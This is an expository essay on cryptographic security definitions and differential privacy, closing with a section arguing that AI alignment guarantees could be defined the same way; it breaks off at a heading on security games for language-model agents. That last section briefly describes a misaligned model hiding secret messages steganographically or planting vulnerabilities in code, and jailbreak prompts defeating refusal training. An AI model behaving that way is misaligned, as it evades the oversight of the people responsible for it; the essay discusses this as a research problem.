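# Defining AI Alignment Guarantees by Indistinguishability, as in Cryptography and Privacy

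## How cryptography defines security by what an adversary cannot tell apart

Modern cryptography defines security by comparing a real system with an ideal one, which is clearly secure because it contains nothing to steal or because a perfectly honest party runs it. The real system counts as secure if no adversary can tell the two apart. These definitions come in two forms. Under an indistinguishability definition, an algorithm receives one of two things, such as an encryption of one message or of another, and must output which one it received. Under a simulation definition, an algorithm called the simulator must reproduce, without having the secret, everything the adversary sees. If it succeeds, the adversary's view contained nothing about the secret, since someone without the secret could have produced the same view.

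Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced this way of defining security in 1982. Cryptographers have since extended it from encryption to proofs, to joint computations among parties that distrust one another, and to statistics about people, where a version called differential privacy permits a measured leak. More recently, some researchers have proposed it for artificial intelligence. In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of a course at MIT, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) propose to address questions of trust in machine-learning models with the procedure that worked for encryption: define the task, model the adversary, define security, and prove it under an assumption. These questions include AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

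### Why "nobody can recover the message" is too weak

Albrecht's lecture slides, *Definitions!*, quote the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway on cryptography before 1982. In his account, the field consisted only of schemes and attacks, and the only reason to trust a scheme was that clever people had tried to break it and failed.

Public-key encryption, then a few years old, relied on trapdoor functions. Anyone can compute such a function f, but only someone who holds a secret, called the trapdoor, can feasibly invert it. To send a message m, one computes f(m) and sends that instead. RSA works this way. The hope was that an eavesdropper who saw f(m) could not feasibly recover m.

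Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, compared this kind of protection to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close relatives will still recognise the person, and even strangers can see the person's height and hair colour.

The relatives stand for messages of a special form. A function may be hard to invert on a typical input but easy to invert on English sentences, and people mostly send things like English sentences. Even a proof of security may not rule this out. Michael Rabin's variant of RSA squares the message modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. He proved that anyone who could decode even a small share of all the squares could also factor n. To do so, one picks a random number i and gives its square to the decoder. About half the time, the decoder returns a square root other than i or −i, which together with i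 gives a factor of n. But suppose the decoder works only on real messages, and real messages are a vanishing fraction of all numbers. The square of a random i then almost never has a real message among its square roots, so someone could decode every real message and still be unable to factor n this way.

Height and hair colour stand for partial information, which a function can leak even when it is hard to invert. For a large prime p and a generator g, computing g^x modulo p is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover x from the result. Yet the last bit of x is easy to find, because x is even exactly when g^x is a square modulo p, and there are fast tests for squares modulo a prime. Goldwasser and Micali cared about such leaks because they wanted to play poker over the telephone. A scheme that hides which card a player holds but leaks its colour is useless for poker, and the computer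 scientist Richard Lipton had already found a one-bit leak in an earlier scheme for the game.

Albrecht considers some obvious ways to reword the requirement, and none of them works. "The attacker does not learn the key" holds for a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted. "The attacker does not learn the message" holds for a scheme that encrypts only the first half of the message. "The attacker learns nothing about the message" fails because the ciphertext usually reveals the message's length.

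### Semantic security

The replacement, which Goldwasser and Micali (1984) called semantic security in *Probabilistic Encryption*, compares an adversary who has the ciphertext with one who does not. In their guessing game, someone draws a message m at random from a distribution the adversary knows, and the adversary must guess some fact about it, f(m). Without the ciphertext, the best strategy is to guess the most likely value. If seven in ten of an office's messages are refusals, an adversary who always guesses "refusal" is right 70% of the time. The scheme is semantically secure if seeing the ciphertext does not raise an efficient adversary's success rate appreciably above 70%, and if it gives as little help with every other fact and every other distribution of messages. The adversary may choose f after seeing the encryption algorithm.

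This definition is indirect because, as Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on such definitions, the direct one fails. The direct definition would require that the adversary can output no information about the message. But an adversary who already knows that the message is in English can correctly output that fact, however good the encryption is. A comparison is needed to distinguish what the ciphertext revealed from what the adversary already knew.

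In Lindell's formulation, for every efficient algorithm A there must be an efficient algorithm A′ such that, for every distribution of messages X, every fact f, every piece of side information h, every polynomial p and every sufficiently long key length n,

Pr[A(ciphertext of X, length of X, h(X)) = f(X)] < Pr[A′(length of X, h(X)) = f(X)] + 1/p(n).

A′ has everything that A has except the ciphertext. Message length appears on both sides, so the definition concedes it openly.

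To prove that a suitable A′ exists for every possible A, we can build an A′ that runs A as a subroutine. A takes a ciphertext as input, which A′ does not have, so A′ generates its own key, encrypts a string of zeros of the right length, and gives A the result. If A cannot tell an encryption of the real message from an encryption of zeros, it must behave almost the same in both cases, so A′ succeeds almost as often as A. Semantic security therefore follows if no efficient algorithm can tell encryptions of two messages apart, a condition that is much easier to test.

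Conversely, semantic security implies indistinguishability. Suppose some algorithm can tell encryptions of m₀ from encryptions of m₁. Choose one of the two messages with equal probability, and let f indicate which was chosen. Given the ciphertext, the algorithm can guess f with probability above one half, which nobody can do without the ciphertext, so semantic security fails. The 1984 paper proves only the first direction, that indistinguishability implies semantic security. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, showed that three rival definitions, the two from Goldwasser and Micali and one from Andrew Yao, are essentially equivalent once some details are adjusted. The equivalence is useful because people want semantic security but find indistinguishability easier to work with.

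### The chosen-plaintext game

The usual test today lets the adversary pick the messages. An algorithm called the challenger runs it as a game.

1. The challenger draws a random key k and a random bit b and keeps both secret.
2. The adversary submits two messages, m₀ and m₁, of equal length.
3. The challenger encrypts m₀ if b is 0 and m₁ if b is 1, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The adversary may repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as its running time allows, choosing each new pair in the light of the earlier ciphertexts.
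5. The adversary outputs a bit b′ and wins if b′ = b.

Random guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's *advantage* is the distance of its success probability from one half, |Pr[b′ = b] − 1/2|. The definition uses the absolute value because flipping the output of a reliably wrong adversary makes it reliably right. Many authors instead define advantage as the difference between the probability that the adversary outputs 1 when b is 1 and when b is 0, which is exactly twice as large. *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2000) uses that convention with a slightly different game, in which the challenger encrypts either the adversary's message or zeros of the same length.

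The restriction to equal lengths matters in practice. Albrecht gives the example of compressing each message before encrypting it with a scheme that is secure in this game. A page of one repeated letter and a page of random letters are equally long but compress to very different sizes, so the adversary can tell them apart by the length of the ciphertext.

An adversary can always win the game against deterministic encryption, in which the same key and message always give the same ciphertext. In the public-key setting, the adversary has the encryption algorithm. It encrypts two different messages of equal length, submits the pair, and checks which of the two ciphertexts comes back. The ciphertexts must differ, because otherwise the receiver could not decrypt them, so the adversary wins every time, with the largest possible advantage of 1/2. In the secret-key setting, it needs one extra query.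 It first submits (m₀, m₀), which returns an encryption of m₀ whatever b is, then submits (m₀, m₁) and compares the results. Basic RSA is deterministic, so it fails this test even if it is hard to invert. This weakness matters in practice. If Alice sends the same ciphertext in reply to a harmless question and an incriminating one, an eavesdropper who knows her answer to the first can infer her answer to the second.

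Secure encryption must therefore be randomized. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the public key consists of n, a product of two large primes, and a suitable number y that is not a square modulo n. To send a 0, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n. To send a 1, the sender picks x the same way and sends yx² mod n. Anyone who knows the prime factors can test whether a number is a square modulo n, and nobody else knows an efficient method. Each bit has an enormous number of possible encryptions, but its ciphertext is as long as n in binary.

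No practical scheme reduces the advantage to exactly zero, because an adversary can always guess the key correctly by luck. The definition instead requires the advantage to be *negligible*. A function μ(n) of the key length n (or, more generally, of a *security parameter*) is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. Albrecht's reason for this threshold is that an adversary that succeeds with probability μ can try again, and its chance of at least one success in m tries is at most m times μ. An efficient adversary has time for only polynomially many tries. That could be enough to succeed if μ is 1/n¹⁰⁰, but if μ is negligible, the chance of success stays negligible, because a polynomial times a negligible function is negligible.

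Engineers need figures for a particular key length, so a concrete version of the definition requires that no adversary running for t steps has advantage above ε. For 128-bit security, one might require t = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 2⁻⁶⁴. For scale, Albrecht estimates that every ARM processor sold up to 2020, running at two gigahertz for a hundred years, would perform about 2¹⁰⁰ operations.

### Efficient observers and unlimited ones

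The same pattern applies to any two probability distributions X and Y. An algorithm D, the distinguisher, receives a sample from one of them and outputs a bit. X and Y are *computationally indistinguishable* if the gap |Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| is negligible for every D that runs in polynomial time. They are *statistically indistinguishable* if the gap is negligible for every D, even one with unlimited computing power.

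A good pseudorandom generator produces strings that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones, even though the two distributions are statistically about as different as distributions can be. The generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string, say 128 bits into 256, so it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. A distinguisher with unlimited time could list all the strings the generator can produce and check whether its sample is on the list. It would mistake a truly random string for the generator's output only about once in 2¹²⁸ times.

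Albrecht adds that no single string is pseudorandom. For any fixed string, a program that contains the string and checks for a match is a trivial distinguisher. Indistinguishability is a property of processes that produce outputs at random, so it does not apply to individual outputs.

### Simulation and zero knowledge

The algorithm A′ above, which faked a ciphertext and ran the adversary on it, was already a simulator. Simulation became a way to define security with zero-knowledge proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In such a proof, a prover wants to convince a verifier that a statement is true without giving away anything else, including why it is true. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning that a cheating prover has at most a negligible chance of convincing the verifier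 of a false one. The requirement that the proof give away nothing else still needs a precise definition.

In a standard example, the prover knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring is hard to find for large networks. In each round, the prover shuffles the three colours at random and sends the verifier a *commitment* to the colour of each point, the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. The verifier names one line, the prover opens the envelopes at its two ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line would fail this check in every round, so enough rounds will expose a cheating prover. Because the prover reshuffles the colours each time, the verifier sees only two random, different colours in each round.

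The definition makes that last remark provable. The proof is *zero knowledge* if a simulator that knows the network but not the colouring can produce a transcript that no efficient distinguisher can tell from a real one. Lindell shows that this is simple for a verifier that follows the rules. The simulator chooses the line first, puts two random different colours in the envelopes at its ends, fills all the other envelopes with zeros, and writes down the conversation as though the line had been chosen after the envelopes were sealed. A distinguisher would have to see into the sealed envelopes to tell this transcript from a real one.

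A verifier that breaks the rules might choose its line after inspecting the envelopes. The simulator therefore guesses a line, prepares the envelopes, and runs the verifier. If the verifier names a different line, the simulator *rewinds* it to its earlier state and tries again. The simulator can do this only in the security proof, not in a real run of the protocol. It needs some power that ordinary participants lack, because otherwise a dishonest prover could run the simulator to produce convincing transcripts and persuade people of falsehoods.

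The choice of adversary changes which protocols pass. If the prover runs all the rounds at once to save time, the simulator can still handle a verifier that follows the rules, but it can't feasibly guess every line that a rule-breaking verifier will pick. The parallel protocol is provably not zero knowledge against such verifiers in the standard sense. The exact wording of the definition matters too. Lindell points out that if the definition allowed a different negligible function for each statement, instead of one for all of them, every statement with a short checkable proof would have a trivial zero-knowledge proof. The simulator could output nothing when the security parameter is small compared with the statement, and find the secret by brute force when it is large.

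### Real and ideal worlds

In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier is supposed to learn only that the statement is true. Often people want to learn the result of a computation on private data. Two hospitals may want to compute a figure from their joint records, or bidders may want to find out who won an auction. In *secure computation*, several parties with private inputs compute an agreed function of those inputs, called the functionality.

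The definition compares the protocol with an ideal world in which all parties give their inputs to an incorruptible third party, who computes the function and returns the outputs. The parties need a protocol because no such third party exists. The protocol is secure if, for every real-world adversary, there is a simulator in the ideal world that produces an indistinguishable result. Any harm an adversary can do against the protocol could therefore also be done against the trusted third party.

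So the definition allows any leak that the answer contains. Suppose two colleagues use a secure protocol to add up their salaries. Each can subtract their own salary from the total to find the other's. The protocol is still secure, because the simulator is given a party's input and output, as in the ideal world, and can compute the other salary from them. A proof of security shows that the protocol reveals no more than the answer does. The parties decide separately, when they choose the function, whether computing the answer is a good idea.

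Lindell's main example is less extreme but has the same feature. In *oblivious transfer* a sender holds two bits, b₀ and b₁, and a receiver wants one of them. The receiver should get the bit it chose and nothing about the other, and the sender should not find out which one that was. The receiver's output is therefore one of the sender's private inputs, by design. For parties who follow the protocol it runs as follows:

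1. The sender picks a trapdoor permutation f (a trapdoor function that maps a set one-to-one onto itself) and sends a description of it, keeping the trapdoor.
2. The receiver sends back two values, y₀ and y₁. For the bit it wants, it picks a random x and computes y = f(x), so it knows what f maps to y. For the other bit it picks y directly, so it does not.
3. The sender inverts both values with the trapdoor and computes from each result a *hard-core bit*, a bit that nobody without the trapdoor can guess from y appreciably better than by tossing a coin. It uses these two bits as masks for b₀ and b₁, flipping each where its mask is 1, and sends both.
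4. The receiver knows the mask for the bit it chose and removes it.

The proof needs a simulator for each side. The sender sees only two values, and the simulator can pick two values at random without knowing the receiver's choice. The result is statistically indistinguishable from the real thing, so no amount of computing power would help the sender find out which bit the receiver took. To simulate the receiver's view, the simulator is given the choice and the chosen bit. It constructs that half properly and fills the other half with a mask that covers no bit. This substitution is hidden only by the difficulty of guessing the hard-core bit, so the sender's protection is computational and therefore weaker than the receiver's.

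It also fails if the receiver cheats. A receiver that computes both values with f knows both masks and can read both bits, and the sender cannot detect this. Cryptographers call an adversary that follows the protocol *semi-honest* and one that deviates from it *malicious*. Most of the difficulty in the field is in extending security against semi-honest adversaries to malicious ones.

In the malicious version, the comparison between the real and ideal worlds has to cover everyone's outputs jointly. Suppose each of two parties should receive its own independent random sample from a pooled list, but a bad protocol gives both the same sample. Each party's view on its own looks exactly as it should, so a definition that checks the views one at a time would accept the protocol, although each party now knows the other's sample. Without an honest majority, it is also impossible in general to guarantee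 that everyone gets their output, because one party may take its own answer and leave. The standard definition therefore lets the adversary do this in the ideal world as well, so that a real protocol can match it.

### Reductions and the hybrid argument

Nobody can check a scheme against every possible adversary, so cryptographers prove that any adversary that breaks the scheme would also solve a problem believed to be hard. This kind of argument is called a *reduction*.

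Take a scheme that encrypts a single message by flipping each bit where the corresponding bit of a pseudorandom generator's output is 1. Suppose an adversary wins the game against it with probability 1/2 + ε. The reduction is an algorithm that receives a string r and must decide whether it is truly random or came from the generator. It plays the challenger by tossing a coin b, taking the adversary's two messages, and encrypting message b with r in place of the generator's output. If r is truly random, the ciphertext is also random and independent of b, so the adversary wins with probability exactly 1/2. If r came from the generator, the adversary wins with probability 1/2 + ε. The reduction answers "generator" whenever the adversary wins, so it gives that answer with probability ε higher when r came from the generator than when r is truly random. If no efficient algorithm can tell the generator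 from true randomness, then ε is negligible. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan quote Micali's summary, "Either way, science wins," meaning that either the scheme is secure or someone has made an advance on a hard problem.

Many reductions need an extra technique because the two things being compared differ in many places, while the hard problem concerns only one. The 1984 paper contains an early example, which Goldwasser and Micali called a sampling walk and later cryptographers would call a *hybrid argument*. Their scheme encrypts bit by bit. Suppose an eavesdropping algorithm outputs 1 with probability P₀ on encryptions of m₀ and P₁ on encryptions of m₁, where P₀ and P₁ differ by more than ε. Changing one bit at a time turns m₀ into m₁ in at most ℓ steps, where ℓ is the length of the message. The probability of outputting 1 changes by more than ε in total, so it must change by more than ε/ℓ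 in at least one step. The messages before and after that step differ in only one bit, so the eavesdropper can tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1 in that position. This amounts to solving the hard problem, which is telling squares from non-squares modulo n.

The argument loses a factor of ℓ, because an advantage of ε against the message gives an advantage of only about ε/ℓ against the single bit. If no one can beat the single-bit problem by more than 2⁻⁶⁴, the proof bounds the advantage against a message of 2²⁰ bits (128 kilobytes) at roughly 2⁻⁴⁴. In the asymptotic theory, this loss is harmless because ℓ is a polynomial, and the argument must have only polynomially many steps. For a fixed key length, the loss weakens the guarantee.

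### Protocols that run alongside others

The early definitions considered a single run of one protocol in isolation. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) gave general definitions under which security survives composition, but only if no two protocols run at the same time. Some natural protocols satisfy these definitions but become insecure when an attacker coordinates just two simultaneous copies. The original definition of zero-knowledge proofs also did not survive composition, and researchers had to devise new definitions.

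Researchers wrote a new security definition for each setting in which a protocol might run, and the definitions grew longer. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, showed how to analyse the protocol alone and still get a guarantee for every setting. An algorithm called the environment stands for everything outside the protocol: other protocols, their users, and their attackers. The environment is a distinguisher that takes part in the run by choosing the parties' inputs, reading their outputs, and exchanging messages with the adversary at any moment. At the end it outputs one bit, its guess as to whether it interacted with the real protocol or with the ideal one and a simulator. The protocol is *universally composable* if no efficient environment can distinguish the two cases with more than negligible advantage.

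This definition supports a composition theorem. An engineer can design a large system as if a trusted third party handled some subtask, then replace every call to that party with a protocol that meets the definition for the subtask. The theorem guarantees that no environment can distinguish the two systems, even when many copies of the protocol run at once and an attacker plays them against each other. The engineer can therefore rely on the whole system after proving each part secure separately.

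This definition is much harder to meet, because the simulator must interact with the environment as it runs and cannot rewind it the way it rewound the verifier. Lindell notes that for a large class of functions, no protocol meets the definition if the parties start with nothing in common, unless most of them are honest. If the parties instead share a random string that everyone trusts and nobody chose, every function can be computed securely again, with any number of corrupted parties.

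### What the definitions take for granted

A security definition covers only the adversary it specifies. Goldwasser and Micali considered a passive eavesdropper. Later cryptographers strengthened the game to cover attackers who could also get some ciphertexts decrypted, by letting the adversary submit ciphertexts as well as messages. When the adversary acts can matter as much as what it can access. Lindell describes a protocol in which a very large group of parties picks a small committee at random to do the work. If the adversary must choose which parties to corrupt before the committee is picked, at least one member will almost surely stay honest, but if it can wait, it can corrupt the whole committee. A definition can also leave out some inputs. In the chosen-plaintext game, the adversary chooses the messages but doesn't have the key, so it cannot ask for an encryption of the key under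 itself. Abadi and Rogaway had to exclude such key cycles from their main theorem, although real systems sometimes contain them.

The definitions also depend on a security parameter that someone can raise. In the 1984 scheme, doubling the length of the primes makes decryption about eight times slower, while an attacker's effort, if the assumption holds, grows faster than any polynomial. "Negligible" refers to this widening gap. Without a parameter to raise, the word has no meaning, and only the concrete version, with its fixed t and ε, remains.

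The gap depends on a hardness assumption. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged that complexity theory could not prove the problems they used were hard, so they relied on number theory problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for centuries. No one has since proved unconditionally that such a problem is hard. Some protocols rely on other assumptions, such as that fewer than a third of the parties collude or that a piece of hardware does what its maker claims.

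The ideal for encryption is a string of zeros, and the ideal for secure computation is a referee who evaluates a function the parties have agreed on. Each can be written down in a line, and whether a scheme meets it is a mathematical question. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan are optimistic about extending the method to machine learning, but they say one difficulty of alignment is that someone must first formalise "doing what humans want" in a way that still holds when a powerful system optimises for it.

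## Differential privacy: indistinguishability with a measured leak

An eavesdropper should learn nothing from an encrypted message, but a statistical agency publishes tables so that people will learn from them, and anyone who wants to pry can read them too. Privacy for statistics therefore needs a different comparison. *Differential privacy*, the one most researchers now use, compares the output of an analysis with the output it would give if one person's record were missing. It allows a limited difference between the two, measured by a number, ε (epsilon).

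### Why semantic security does not work for statistics

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not learn without it. This is very close to semantic security, which was defined five years later. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork's *Differential Privacy* proved that a useful database cannot meet this standard.

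Her example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose Gross's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height with access to the database, but learns very little without it. Dalenius's standard therefore fails, even if Gross's own record is not in the database.

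*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) turns the example into a general proof. Suppose readers learn facts w from a release that they could not have guessed. Someone who knows the whole database picks a secret y and extracts from w a string of bits r that looks random to anyone who does not know w. They then flip each bit of y where the corresponding bit of r is 1, and give the adversary the result as side information. This string looks random to the adversary until they see the release, which lets them compute r, undo the flips and read y. Adding noise to the release does not prevent this if readers still learn something close to w, because the side information can include an error-correcting hint that lets everyone compute the same r. Limits on computing power do not help much either, since both sides of the attack take little computation.

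Dwork and Naor concede that this adversary is contrived. But the proof applies to any release that is informative enough, and they conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids the problem because only the recipient has the key, so a ciphertext can be useful to the recipient and useless to an eavesdropper. A published table has no key to separate its users from its adversaries. Secure computation does not solve the problem, because it does not determine which functions are safe to compute.

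### The same analysis with and without one record

Gross could not have protected her height by staying out of the database. Dwork therefore gave up on preventing every disclosure and instead guaranteed that no disclosure becomes much more likely because a particular person took part. The definition comes from a 2006 conference paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, who originally called the property ε-indistinguishability. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017) is the revised journal version.

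Let M be a randomized analysis, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one additional person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. Two distributions that satisfy it are *(ε, δ)-indistinguishable*. The original definition had no δ, which is equivalent to setting δ = 0.

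The probabilities come only from M's random choices. The definition assumes nothing about how the data arose or what the adversary already knows, which may include every record except the one in question. It also places no limit on the adversary's computing power, so unlike most guarantees in cryptography, it does not depend on a hardness assumption.

Differential privacy can also be defined by simulation, and the two definitions are equivalent up to a factor of two in ε. The simulator receives the dataset with one person's record removed and must reproduce what the adversary sees, to within ε. It can do so by running the analysis on the remaining records. The *reference object*, which the real output must be indistinguishable from, is therefore an analysis of everyone else's data. Whoever holds the data could run this analysis, unlike the reference object in secure computation, which relies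 on a trusted third party that does not exist.

### Randomized response

One method that satisfies the definition predates it by four decades. In 1965, Stanley Warner proposed a way to survey people about embarrassing or illegal conduct. In a common version, each respondent privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Each answer is therefore true with probability three quarters.

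Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3 for either response, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, with δ = 0. This calculation compares two datasets that differ in one person's answer. Another definition in use compares datasets with and without that person, and switching between the two definitions can change ε by a factor of two.

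The survey can still estimate the share p of respondents who would truthfully say yes, because the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 400 out of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate of p is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%. The coin tosses give the estimated count of 300 a standard error of about 27 people. If the respondents trust someone with their true answers, that person can publish a much more accurate count for the same ε by adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 to the true count. Dwork and colleagues proved that scaling the noise to the largest change that one record can make to the answer, divided by ε, is enough.

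Now suppose a distinguisher sees one person's answer and must guess whether the truth is yes or no, when both were equally likely beforehand. Its best strategy is to believe the answer, which makes it right 75% of the time. More generally, when δ is zero, no output can multiply the odds by more than e^ε. A distinguisher that starts from even odds is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and a positive δ raises this limit by at most δ/2. The same limit on the change in odds applies to an adversary who starts with other beliefs. If an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that someone committed an offence, a yes answer raises that chance to about 3%.

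Dwork and colleagues also describe Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou's interpretation of differential privacy in terms of hypothesis tests. Suppose an investigator tests whether someone's true answer is yes, and the test raises a false alarm with probability α. The probability that it detects a real yes is at most e^ε·α + δ. With randomized response and a false alarm rate of 5%, the test can detect at most 15% of real yes answers.

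### Why the leak cannot be negligible

An encryption scheme would be badly broken if a distinguisher could be right 75% of the time, an advantage of 1/4 over guessing. Differential privacy has to allow leaks this large, or at least larger than cryptography allows, and the hybrid argument shows why. We can turn any dataset of n people into any other by replacing one record at a time. If each replacement changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε, all n replacements change it by at most e^(nε). With 1,000 people and an ε of one in a million, that factor is about 1.001. The analysis would then give nearly the same distribution of outputs for every possible dataset, so it would reveal almost nothing about the data. A useful analysis therefore needs an ε of at least roughly 1/n, which is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

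Because the leak is this large, it matters how we measure it. Cryptographers usually measure the difference between the two probabilities. Consider an analysis that publishes each person's complete record with probability 1/100. Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/100, but in a dataset of 10,000 people, the analysis publishes about 100 complete records. When δ is zero, differential privacy rules this analysis out because it limits the ratio of the probabilities instead. An output that contains Alice's record has probability 1/100 if she is in the data and zero if she is not, so no finite ε is large enough. Dwork and colleagues call accepting such analyses a "lottery" philosophy and find it unpalatable because it sacrifices a few people every time.

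If δ is too large, the definition permits the lottery, which satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100. So δ must be much smaller than 1/n. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) reports a common rule of thumb that δ should be below 1/n².

### How the leak adds up

Further computation on a differentially private output cannot increase ε unless it uses the original data again. This property is called *post-processing*. It holds because a distinguisher could run the same computation itself, and the original bound already covers every distinguisher.

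The guarantee also holds when an adversary combines the output with other sources. Researchers once identified Netflix subscribers in supposedly anonymous viewing records by matching the records with entries in the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) explains that differential privacy defeats this kind of attack because IMDb would help the attacker no more against people in the Netflix data than against people outside it.

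The bounds on privacy loss from separate analyses of the same people add up, a property known as *composition*. If one analysis has ε₁ and another has ε₂, together they have an ε of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This holds even if the analyst chooses the second analysis after seeing the result of the first, or if two hospitals with some patients in common publish statistics independently.

Suppose an interviewer asks the same person the same question five times, and the person tosses new coins each time. The total ε is 5 ln 3, or about 5.5, which describes the worst case, where five yeses in a row move even odds to 243 to 1. Usually the answers are mixed, and a distinguisher that goes with the majority is right only about 90% of the time. If the person instead tosses coins once and repeats the same answer, the repetitions add nothing to ε, because repeating an answer is a form of post-processing.

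Later theorems give a smaller total if we accept a small δ. A hundred analyses with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10 by simple addition, or about 6.3 with a δ of one in a million. The total still grows without limit as analyses are added. Negligible leaks stay negligible over any feasible number of uses, but a fixed ε can add up to a large total after a few dozen, so practitioners treat it as a budget. Dwork and Roth point out that no method can avoid this entirely, because overly accurate answers to too many questions let an attacker reconstruct the data.

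*Group privacy* follows the same arithmetic. If an analysis has a given ε for one person, it has kε for a group of k people. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a distinguisher facing even odds can guess correctly whether one particular person took part at most 52.5% of the time. For a family of five who would all take part or all stay out, the limit is 62%, and for a group of 100 it is 99.995%. Dwork expected the protection to fade for large groups, since the release is meant to reveal facts about them. But the protection also fades for one person who contributes 100 records if the definition protects each record separately.

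### What people can still infer

Suppose a differentially private study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a participant smokes raises his premiums. The study has harmed him, and the insurer knows more about his health than before. But his information did not leak by the standard of differential privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion, and his premiums would have risen, even if he had refused to take part.

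Differential privacy does not protect Terry Gross either. The average height of Lithuanian women is nearly the same with or without any one woman's record, so an agency can publish it accurately with a small ε. Anyone who has heard the remark can then work out Gross's height. Someone who thinks that Gross or the smoker has lost privacy can accept the mathematics and still object that differential privacy makes the wrong comparison.

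### The values of ε in practice

Khavkin and Toch surveyed 140 commercial and governmental configurations of differential privacy and found a median ε of 2.7 for companies and 5.8 for governments and non-profits, compared with 0.1 in academic papers. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the Census Bureau used an ε of 17.14 for the 2020 US Census person file, and argues that such large values do not fit the theory. The table shows what these values of ε allow, ignoring the tiny contribution of δ.

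| Use | ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Highest possible success rate from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in academic papers | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| Choosing key photos in Apple's Photos app | 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| Median for companies | 2.7 | 15 times | 94% |
| Next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard | 4.79 | 120 times | 99.2% |
| Median for governments and non-profits | 5.8 | 330 times | 99.7% |
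| 2020 US Census, persons file | 17.14 | 28 million times | 99.999996% |

For the values of ε at the bottom of the table, the definition guarantees almost nothing. Attackers may not reach the success rates listed there, because ε only sets an upper limit. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) notes that in audits of machine-learning systems, attackers have achieved less than the guarantees allow. But showing that a system with ε = 17 is safe in practice requires an argument beyond the definition.

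The figures are also hard to compare, because ε means little until we know what it protects. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) calls this the privacy unit. It may be a person, a household, a single event, or everything one user does in a day. In the list of deployments on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, Damien Desfontaines reports that Apple used ε = 16 per user per day to discover new words that people type. By simple addition, that allows ε = 112 per user over a week.

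Nobody has settled how large ε may be. OpenDP, an open-source project that hosts a registry of deployments, says there are few guidelines and that a reasonable threshold often depends on the context. Khavkin and Toch found that some organizations follow regulations or common practice, some adjust ε until the results are accurate enough, and some choose it arbitrarily. Cryptographers can usually avoid this choice by using a longer key, which doesn't reduce accuracy for the recipient, whereas halving ε in the noisy count above doubles the noise for every reader.

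## The view that alignment guarantees can be defined the same way

Supporters of this view think AI safety is roughly at the stage encryption had reached before 1982. A developer trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, someone finds a prompt that gets around this, the developer fixes that, and someone finds another. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes attacks and defences evolving together, which leaves existing defences unprepared for future attacks. Cryptographers escaped a similar cycle when they defined what a secure scheme was, and supporters hope AI researchers can escape theirs too.

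Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, argues that definitions changed cryptography more than new algorithms or proofs did. A definition lets people compare schemes that resist different attacks and reuse a proof about one component in a larger system. People can also show that a definition is wrong and replace it, as cryptographers have done several times. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, stresses that people invent definitions rather than discover them, and suspects that definitions could change other fields too. So the first definition of alignment would not have to be right, as long as it was precise enough for someone to find the mistake.

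Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, gives a reason more specific to AI. A misaligned model could hide a secret message in an innocent-looking picture (steganography) or plant a vulnerability in a long program. Some of these harms are provably undetectable by anyone who inspects only the output. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai complains that researchers study alignment rather like biology, observing whatever has evolved, even though people design AI. He wants mechanisms that stay secure against an adversary with more computing power and intelligence than the designer. Cryptographers have experience with this problem because their proofs cover every efficient adversary, including those smarter than the cryptographers.

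### A security game for language-model agents

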